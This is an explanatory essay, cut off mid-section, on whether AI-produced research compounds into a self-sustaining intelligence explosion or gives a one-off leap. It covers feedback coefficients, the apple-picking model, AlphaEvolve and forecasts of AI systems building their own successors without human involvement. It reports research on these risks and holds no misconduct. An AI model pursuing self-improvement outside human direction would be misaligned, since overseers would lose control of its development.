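# Whether AI-Made Research Compounds or Gives a One-Off Leap

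## How a discovery reaches the next AI model, and what compounding means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce original research, especially in mathematics and increasingly in the study of AI itself. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry. Later that year, the company published ten more mathematical results from its latest model, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026).

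Results like these can affect later progress in two ways. They may add to what people know without changing the speed of research, which is a one-off leap. Or they may make the next AI model a better researcher than it would otherwise have been, so that it finds more, and its findings improve the model after it. The gains then compound, like interest left in a savings account.

Experts disagree about which of these to expect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two camps. One expected AI to take over AI research rapidly and reach very advanced capabilities, while the other expected slower progress and a much earlier plateau.

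The debate goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually cite as 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The later dispute is mostly about whether that certainty is justified. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast it as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a gain in intelligence produces.

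### Four paths from one model to the next

A large language model, the kind of system behind much of this work, consists mainly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network influences the others. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. The text runs up to a date called the training cutoff. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

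A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that they don't change when a user praises or corrects an answer. The model can still take in new information through its context, the text available to it while it works.

In February 2026 a team of eleven, under the name First Proof, gave AI companies and anyone else one week to prove ten lemmas, the smaller propositions that mathematicians prove on the way to a large theorem. The lemmas came from papers that the team's members had written but not yet released. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the team chose questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and the models had some success, with varying degrees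 of autonomy.

Suppose a model proves a new lemma of this kind. Proving it does not change the model. The proof is text in the record of one session, and a second copy of the same model, started a minute later, does not have it. The lemma can get from that record to a later model in four ways.

The oldest route is through the research literature. Mathematicians discuss a result in seminars, circulate it among experts, post it on a preprint site and then submit it to a journal for peer review (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An AI developer eventually collects the paper, along with a vast number of other pages, and pretrains its next model on them. A result that appears after that model's training cutoff has to wait for the following generation. Much can be lost on the way, because authors tend to leave out their failed attempts, the developer's filters may drop the paper, and one paper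 among so many pages may change the model's weights only slightly.

Some results skip most of these steps. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced one in a post on X made up of 24,000 plus and minus signs. They describe perpendicular vectors that point to the corners of a 668-dimensional cube, which mathematicians believed possible but nobody had managed to construct. Anthropic's model Claude helped. Publishing this way is quick, but a model trained on the post alone would get the vectors and none of the reasoning that led to them.

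Reading in context is faster still. A researcher, or a search tool attached to the model, places the lemma and its proof in the context, and the model can use them immediately. Even the model that found the lemma can use it this way. Transformer puts the context capacity of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. But reading the lemma doesn't change the model's weights, so someone or something has to find it and supply it again in the next session. Toner and colleagues make the general point that current systems can work only with what was in their training data or what comes with the task.

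A developer can also put the proof straight into the successor's training without publishing it first. The simplest way is to use it as synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. The developer checks the proof and, if it holds, adds it to the successor's training text. Another way is to turn the lemma into a reinforcement learning exercise. The successor sees only the statement and attempts a proof many times, and a checking program scores each attempt. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, is an early example of this kind of training in mathematics. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in a total of three days.

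Such exercises can pass on more than the lemma. If the training works, the successor gets better at finding proofs of that sort, including proofs nobody has written down. Developers already use models to produce the exercises. One employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a way to score them) for future models, far more than he could have made himself. This is one person's account, and it doesn't cover how much those environments improved the models. The path also depends on the checking, because any error that gets through is trained into the successor's weights.

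The last path, which works only for discoveries that apply to AI itself, is for the developer to build the discovery into the code that trains or runs the next model. For example, a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Once engineers add such a technique to the training code, it shapes the next model's weights. The model benefits even if its training data never mentions the technique, so the training cutoff doesn't matter.

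Mathematical discoveries can occasionally reach the next model this way too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites an early example from 2022, when AI found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Most lemmas have no such use. Human researchers, not AI, devised the self-distillation technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models that had never seen the paper on it could find an equally good improvement on their own, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains. The path works for any such discovery, whether made by humans or AI, but that doesn't tell us how many good ones AI will produce.

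### The feedback coefficient

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what "compounding" means. Suppose the first leap doubles research output three times, an eightfold rise. The feedback coefficient is the share of one model generation's gain that returns as a further gain in the next. It is a simplification for illustration, and no laboratory has measured it. A model generation is one newly trained model, so running the same model longer or in more copies does not count as a new generation. Each generation adds the previous generation's gain multiplied by the coefficient.

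| Feedback coefficient | Doublings added by generations 1 to 4 | Total after four | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | The total stays at 3 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | about 5.6 | The total approaches 6 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Every generation adds 3 more |
| 1.2 | 3, 3.6, 4.32, 5.18 | about 16.1 | Each leap exceeds the last |

For any coefficient below 1, the total approaches 3 divided by (1 minus the coefficient). At 0.1, the total ends near 3.3 doublings, which hardly differs from a one-off leap. At 0.9, it approaches 30 doublings, a billionfold rise, and an observer would struggle to tell the first few generations from those of a process with no limit.

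Three positions in the debate correspond to ranges of the coefficient. People who expect a single leap think it is near zero, because too little of a discovery gets into the next model. People who expect automated research to feed itself think it is one or more, or soon will be, as Good assumed when he wrote "unquestionably". A third group thinks the feedback is real but weak. The writer Ramez Naam, who belongs to this group, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds loosely to a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.2, so the first leap in the example above would grow from 3 doublings to between 3.3 and 3.75. His estimate is close to the single-leap position, though he still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology.

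Published models use quantities similar to the coefficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study what they call the core feedback loop, meaning how much a one-unit increase in a model's capabilities raises those of the next generation. They derive a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities (percentage responses of one quantity to another), and it is also one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "reproduction number" like the one in epidemiology. He takes the boost that a better model could give to research, multiplies it by the fraction that remains after the whole development process, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below. These quantities can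 change over time. In Burtsev's model, the number can rise above one for a while and then fall back as the remaining problems get harder.

On any of the four paths, losing most of a discovery lowers the coefficient, while delay leaves it unchanged and only lengthens the time between generations. With a coefficient of 1, research output doubles three times in two years if a new generation arrives every two years, and twelve times if one arrives every six months. Forethought calls this interval the generation time. In Burtsev's model, too, delay does not affect the reproduction number. So the slowness of the literature route alone cannot make a leap one-off. The route would also have to lose nearly all of the gain, or later gains would have to become much harder to find.

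The literature route has one advantage here, since a published result is open to every laboratory. Burtsev shows that when laboratories' improvements help one another, the field as a whole can be above one even when each laboratory alone is below it.

### What does not count as compounding

Discoveries contribute to the feedback coefficient only when some later model does better research because of them. One model can make a long run of discoveries without this compounding, though the two are easily confused. The ten results that OpenAI published came from a single model, and running such a model on more problems, for longer or in more copies, will produce more results. Those results may be worth a great deal to mathematics even if they don't improve a later model's research.

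A series of better models isn't enough to show compounding either, because models also improve when developers spend more on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total quantity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth that fast could produce steadily better models even if the feedback coefficient were zero. This is why they define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

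Compounding requires that the discoveries themselves cause the improvement, which is much harder to establish than either of the other two. The ideal test would train two successors with the same computing power and staff, one with the AI-made discoveries and one without, and compare how well each does research. Existing evaluations measure pieces of the loop, such as whether a model can replicate a paper or complete a long engineering task, but Burtsev points out that they do not yet identify how a gain in research ability affects later AI development. The speed of progress doesn't show whether discoveries are compounding either. In his model, a heavily funded field can progress quickly with a reproduction number below one, and a loop that has just passed one can start too slowly for anyone to notice.

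## The case that automated research gives a single leap

People who expect a single leap think that the feedback coefficient is close to zero. Their case has five premises:

1. A model's research ability rests on methods that it learned from human writing.
2. Its discoveries mostly apply those methods or combine them.
3. Running the same model for longer soon exhausts what it can reach.
4. Its discoveries help a later model only once they are in that model's training data.
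5. They get there slowly and with heavy losses, because people must first check, understand, explain and reuse them.

If all five premises hold, a new model produces a burst of results, the burst ends, and hardly any of the results make the next model a better researcher. This case combines premises from different writers. None of the writers named below defends all five, and some reject the conclusion.

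### Old methods and new results

A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, so its research methods presumably come from there too. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that changing the data usually improves a model more than any new technique does. If nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, some other design might have learned from the same web text.

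Reinforcement learning complicates this argument, because a model that practises on problems can find methods nobody has written down. Go programs found new patterns of play by playing against themselves. Sceptics doubt that the same can happen in mathematics. They argue that a Go program practises the game it will later play, whereas a model trained to do mathematics would have to find the ideas that a future research problem needs, which amounts to doing the research in advance.

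Even if the premise is true, it proves little by itself. Human mathematicians also learn their methods from earlier writing, and their discoveries have built on one another for centuries. The argument holds only if AI discoveries also add little to the stock of methods.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* makes this case for results up to August 2026. It argues that some AI results are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was quick to check but hard to find among a large number of candidates. Other results apply a known technique where no expert had thought to use it. The unit distance result drew on algebraic number theory, and specialists in that field would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked, but they had no reason to. The essay finds no case yet of an AI building a substantial new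 theory to solve a problem, though it predicts that this will come, probably "sooner rather than later".

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give similar cases from research on AI and computing. One is a 142-fold speed-up on a benchmark problem, which came from replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard numerical library. In another, an AI system beat the best human versions of a piece of code used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15%. The experts who had set that task called the system's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

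Some mathematicians think this underrates the models. Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted in Physics World, says the unit distance proof shows that the models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Part of the disagreement is about how to distinguish a new idea from a clever combination of existing ones, and there is no agreed test for that.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) found no example of a language model turning its training data into a new idea that people can build on. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that one of them, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers,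 would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". But an important result can come from familiar methods. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to work out what the model found and how, so nobody can yet say how much of the October release is recombination.

Research that only recombines known methods can still compound. Suppose a model can reliably chain five steps of reasoning, and it proves five lemmas that take five steps each. A successor with the same limit can use each lemma as a single step, so it can reach a result 25 original steps away. That result consists entirely of known methods, but the successor got further because of its predecessor's work. Recombination leads to a one-off leap only if later models can't reuse the results, or if the results aren't useful for reaching others.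 An isolated counterexample may well not be useful in this way, since it settles one question without necessarily raising another.

### A model in which AI cannot move the frontier

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans works out what follows if AI can only fill gaps. He places every research question on a line. People know the answers at certain points, and the further a question lies from those points, the less certain its answer is. In his model, an AI tool perfectly answers any question between two neighbouring known points, as long as the gap is no wider than the tool's range. It cannot help beyond the outermost points. For example, if researchers know a drug's effects at 10mg and 50mg, the tool can predict the effect at 30mg but not at 100mg.

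In this model, the tool's own answers have a feedback coefficient of zero. Adding all of them to the stock of knowledge would only fill gaps that the tool could already cover. The outermost points would stay where they were, so the tool could answer nothing new until a human discovery moved the frontier.

However, Gans assumes this limit without testing it, citing what he describes as the prevailing view of generative AI at the time. Later the same year, *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) modelled the opposite case, in which AI does create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with distance from what people already know. So Gans's earlier model shows what follows from the recombination premise but is not evidence for it.

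Its main result is about how human scientists respond to the tool. Suppose research costs almost nothing and the model's parameter for the importance of precision is 10. Without AI, a discovery at distance d beyond the frontier is worth d − d²/60, because the questions in between remain uncertain. The best distance is 30, where a discovery is worth 15. With AI, a discovery within the tool's range is worth the full d, because the tool then answers all the questions in between.

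| Range of the AI tool | Best distance for the scientist | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 (ignore the tool) | 15 |
| 20 | 20 (stay within its range) | 20 |
| 40 | 40 (go further than before) | 40 |

A moderately good tool therefore makes research less ambitious, while a very good one makes it more ambitious. The middle case disappears if research is expensive enough. In another version of the paper, Gans adds AI tools that scientists use in their own work. These tools make research in established areas cheaper and draw scientists towards it.

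The case in the bottom row fits the single-leap view poorly. A tool with no original ideas lets every later human discovery go further, and this lasting gain in the speed of research is more than a one-off leap. The gain still does not compound, because nothing the scientists discover extends the tool's range.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, have the most developed account of how a burst of discoveries runs out. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by itself, picks faster but reaches only the lower part. With both at work, the share of apples left on the tree is:

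λ × e^(−(H + A)) + (1 − λ) × e^(−H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach. H is spending on human effort multiplied by the rate at which that spending finds apples, and A is the same for agents. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 50 of them within the agent's reach. Each week, a person picks 40% of the apples left on the tree, and an agent picks 80% of those left within its reach. In the first week each picks 40 apples, so they look equally good. In this model, two people working for one week pick as much as one person working for two, and the same is true of agents.

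| Weeks of effort | People alone pick | Agents alone pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 48 |
| 3 | 78 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 87 | 49.9 |

One agent picks as many apples as one person, but two agents pick 48 and two people pick 64. The second agent adds only 8, which a person could have picked in a little over a quarter of a week. No number of agents can pick more than 50, which one person could pick in about 1.4 weeks. A person and an agent working together also pick 64, so the first agent is as useful as a second colleague.

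If a week of agent time costs as much as a week of human time, the best plan is to buy about half a week of agent time, enough to pick 27 apples, and spend the rest of the budget on people. If agent time costs a tenth as much, the best point to switch to people comes after about 2.1 agent-weeks and 48 apples. A lower price therefore justifies buying more agent time before the switch, but it doesn't raise the ceiling of 50 apples.

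This is a one-off leap because progress returns to its old proportional rate after the switch. Suppose the agent has worked for one week and left 60 apples. It has saved one week of human work, but a person still finds 40% of the remaining apples each week, as before. Most models of automated research instead give a lasting acceleration, because they treat AI as a multiplier on human productivity or as extra workers equal to people. They also measure knowledge with a single number. Cunningham and Shetty count the low and high apples separately, so in their model an agent can make much more progress on one tree than on another with the same number of apples picked.

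On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could reach the equivalent of about one week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, though better models have appeared since. Their evidence includes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch experiment and the nanoGPT speedrun, in which AI found real but mostly shallow improvements. *Beyond hill climbing*, an article in the investor's publication Air Street Press, reports a similar pattern from a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind. According to the article, research agents on long projects stop improving at the point where people keep going.

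In its October release, OpenAI reported that its model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The model used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution, mostly from a single prompt. OpenAI has not published data on the problems the model failed to solve, so the release doesn't show whether the model has run out of problems it can solve or only needs more time on the rest.

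A stronger agent starts a new round. If it can reach 70 of the 100 apples, it picks most of those that people have left among the next 20, and then spending moves back to people. Cunningham and Shetty expect a series of such jumps, and the mathematician Terence Tao expects the same in AI's work on Paul Erdős's open problems. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress will look smoother than this, because new models appear often, people also use AI to speed up their own work, and human discoveries open up new tasks for agents.

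In the basic model, the stronger agent comes from outside the model. In an extended version, the apples an agent picks make the next agent taller. Whether this process sustains itself depends on how many apples hang just above the agent's current reach. Suppose each extra centimetre of reach exposes two apples, and each apple adds a quarter of a centimetre to the next agent. A gain of 10 centimetres then leads to a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on, which corresponds to a feedback coefficient of 0.5. If each centimetre exposes five apples instead, the coefficient is 1.25 and each gain is larger than the last. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as only a proof of concept.

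The apple-picking model does not settle the dispute, because it predicts that one agent's burst of progress will end, but the next burst depends on the area of research. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has few easy improvements left, because testing a change at scale is slow and expensive. They think agents may do better on prompts and on the software around a model, where tests are cheap. In mathematics, most theorems have no direct use in building a model, so an agent that proves them makes its successor more capable only if the successor can learn something from them.

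### How much reaches the next model

Understanding AI supports the premise that this learning has to happen in training. When o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was new, it argued that a model was unlikely to learn a concept from examples in its context if the concept was missing from its training data. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was still exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

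If the premise is right, every discovery has to wait for the next model generation, which slows compounding without lowering the feedback coefficient. The premise is also too broad, since a new training technique can go straight into the next model's code.

The last premise is that some results are lost as well as delayed. OpenAI published its manuscripts quickly by putting them all online at once, but many run to more than 100 pages. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with formal proof code, and OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for just ten, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has already withdrawn three manuscripts that had no formal proof code, according to thezvi.

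Mathematicians also worry more broadly about results that nobody digests. After OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. Bessis observes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that much of the hard work in mathematics is making sense of existing results. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls anyway, though he stresses that this is not a prediction.

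These concerns are mainly about human understanding. They apply to later models only if one assumes that a model cannot learn much from a proof until people have digested it. That assumption may be false, particularly where a computer can check the proof.

Even if people have to digest the results first, only the results they neglect lower the coefficient. The effect may be smaller than one would expect from the number of neglected papers, because people would probably start with the most promising results.

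Automated research therefore gives a true one-off leap only if the model runs out of results it can reach and almost nothing in those results helps its successor. Gains could still compound even if models depended on human methods and their discoveries weren't used until the next training run, years later.

### Why the leaps keep coming

One objection to the single-leap view is that each new model seems to bring another leap, with several in 2026 alone. The unit distance result came in May, the Navier–Stokes claim in September and the large release in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge published a formal proof of 17 million lines of code the same day.

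The Navier–Stokes claim and the October release came from one model, so they belong to the same leap. They show how much that model could achieve, but not whether its work helped improve later models. The single-leap view is best read as predicting one leap per model generation. Its defenders can say that later models improved for other reasons, such as more chips, more staff and better data.

If extra chips and staff added 3 doublings of research output with every generation, the record would be 3, 3, 3, 3. A feedback coefficient of 1 with no extra chips or staff would produce the same record, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart even after a long run of leaps.

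But the reply doesn't show that the coefficient is zero either. Toner and colleagues found that the leading companies already use AI to speed up their own research, often putting new models to work internally before release. Those models presumably contributed something to their successors. AI systems also now help to produce training data, and if data matters as much as Freethink claims, this is one of the likelier ways for gains to compound.

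The Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it is to trace such effects. OpenAI's partial result appeared about six weeks before Alpöge announced a full proof, but the timing doesn't establish that the partial result helped. If Claude did read the earlier result in context and use it, one model's discovery would have helped another without entering its training data.

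## The case that automated research feeds itself

People who expect AI research to compound point first to discoveries about AI itself. A faster way to run a calculation, a better training method or a better set of practice tasks can be used to build the next model without passing through the research literature. Google has documented a case in which AI found an improvement that was then used in training later models. Nobody has yet shown that those models made more discoveries because of it.

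### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes a second program to score the results. The system prompts Gemini with some earlier versions and their scores to generate a change. It then runs the changed program, scores it and stores it in a database, and later attempts start from the better versions.

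One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the multiplication of large matrices (grids of numbers) in Gemini's training. A small program called a kernel does this multiplication on a chip by cutting the matrices into tiles and working through them. A poor choice of tile size leaves the chip idle until data arrives. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

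This discovery was unusually easy to check. A tiling rule only affects how the kernel divides up the work, so a bad rule makes the multiplication slow but not wrong. AlphaEvolve timed each candidate on Google's AI chips. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users and kept half of the shapes out of the search to test whether the winning rule also worked on new ones.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google then put the rule into the code it uses to train Gemini. According to Novikov and colleagues, a few days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering. Google DeepMind (2025) gave the same percentages when it announced the system, but said the engineering work took weeks.

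The two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that improvements of all kinds double the efficiency of AI software about every six months. At that pace, a 1% saving equals less than three days of ordinary progress. Google would need 69 such savings, each on top of the last, to halve the training time.

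AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It sped up another kernel, used for running a finished model, by 32%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and estimate that each turn of the loop takes months.

There is some evidence that a better Gemini would make a better AlphaEvolve. When the team restricted the system to a single small model, it did worse on a mathematical test problem. But the tiling rule made Gemini cheaper to train, which doesn't necessarily make it a better researcher. Google could spend the saving on a slightly longer training run, though the effect of an extra 1% would be very hard to detect. Novikov and colleagues suggest training new models on AlphaEvolve's output next, which might pass on some of its ability as well as the savings.

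The gains are small partly because AlphaEvolve improves one piece of code at a time. *ForgeTrain* (2026) contrasts this with using AI to build a whole training framework, the software that manages a training run. A larger piece of code offers more room for improvement but is harder to check, because engineers can test a kernel by itself, while a framework may have faults that appear only over an entire training run.

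### The software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the research that improves AI software. AI would choose the questions, design and run the experiments, and build the results into new systems. Software here means everything except the chips, including network designs, training methods, data, prompts and the tools around a model. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which such research keeps speeding up AI progress without additional hardware.

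Eth and Davidson leave out new hardware because sceptics often argue that an intelligence explosion would have to wait for better chips, which take years to design and manufacture. If software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, this objection would fail. Eth and Davidson do expect the supply of chips to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely.

The argument depends heavily on how many copies of a model can run at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the leading models and would rise to millions within a few years.

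Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a newer estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They reckon that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the workforce would be between 2 million and 200 million.

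This calculation assumes that every copy does expert work at today's running costs, and that OpenAI uses all this capacity for research and none for its customers. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computing time needed to fall quickly afterwards, as software becomes more efficient.

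They guess that such a workforce might double software efficiency every month or two instead of every six months. That would be a large speedup, but it could still be a one-off. Progress will keep accelerating only if the improvements expand the workforce faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The table compares what happens when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one with what happens when it takes only one and a half times as many.

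| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows but never stops. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, which is impossible, so physical limits or other obstacles must eventually slow progress.

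If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gets the same steady growth from a simpler equation, dC/dt = kC, where C is the AI's research ability and k is a constant. The equation assumes compounding, because it makes ability grow in proportion to itself. Lermen acknowledges that it also assumes automated research can overcome diminishing returns and shortages of data and hardware.

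Past data can suggest which case is closer to reality, but Eth and Davidson's best guess for the returns to software research, adjusted for fixed hardware, is a range that includes both cases. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

Eth and Davidson also consider two practical obstacles. One is that researchers need chips to run experiments, and a larger workforce doesn't come with more chips. They reply that experiments need less computing power as software becomes more efficient, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

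The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If each run is shorter than the last, training time delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

These replies show that the obstacles may not be fatal, but not that the workarounds would be good enough. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a further problem with the historical data. Software improved while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have found many of the improvements only because they could run larger experiments each year. With fixed hardware, the same amount of research might achieve much less.

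### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their argument.

It claims that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Chan and colleagues note that this kind of feedback isn't new, since better computer chips have long helped engineers design the next ones. AI may differ by doing a larger share of the work. As it takes over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

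They describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. It is most favourable on the question of diminishing returns, where the central estimates for three areas of AI research are above the level needed for acceleration. Those estimates are highly uncertain, though, and come from the same period of growing computing power.

On computing power, they concede that the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. To address tasks that resist automation, they rely on a theoretical model in which explosive growth is still possible if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough.

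Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the evidence. This is a claim about what could happen, and the paper gives no probability. The call for urgency rests largely on how much would be at stake.

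### The laboratories' aims and Clark's forecast

OpenAI is openly trying to automate its own research. Lermen reports that Pachocki predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It also said that, by its own measurements, it had already reached the intern goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

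Anthropic is also working on automated researchers for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI behave as intended. A startup called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research. These commitments make it more likely that someone will succeed if success is possible, but a target date is weak evidence that it is possible.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark argued that an AI system would probably soon be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027.

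Clark's main argument is that most AI research is routine engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks, and enlarge the system again. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. Clark doubts that AI can yet produce radically new ideas, so he accepts much of the single-leap view's claim that AI mostly recombines known methods. But he thinks AI could still improve itself without such ideas, only more slowly.

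He supports this with results from many benchmarks. In one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI agents do less well on PostTrainBench, where they fine-tune small models. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams produced. Both tests have a clear numerical score, but there is usually no such score for choosing which research to do.

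Clark's forecast is also about automation rather than compounding. In the paper-writing model, AI does all the research in both cases, but progress still slows in one.

Clark and OpenAI have an interest in the outcome, because the expectation of much more capable AI helps OpenAI and Clark's company attract investors and staff. They also see unpublished results that might justify more confidence than outsiders have. Clark says he reached his view reluctantly and from public information, so others can check his evidence. He adds that if automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

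### From AI research to mathematics and biology

For discoveries about AI, this case counters two premises of the single-leap argument. The tiling rule improved Gemini's training without being in the training data, and it didn't have to go through the research literature. The case doesn't show whether a model soon runs out of discoveries it can make.

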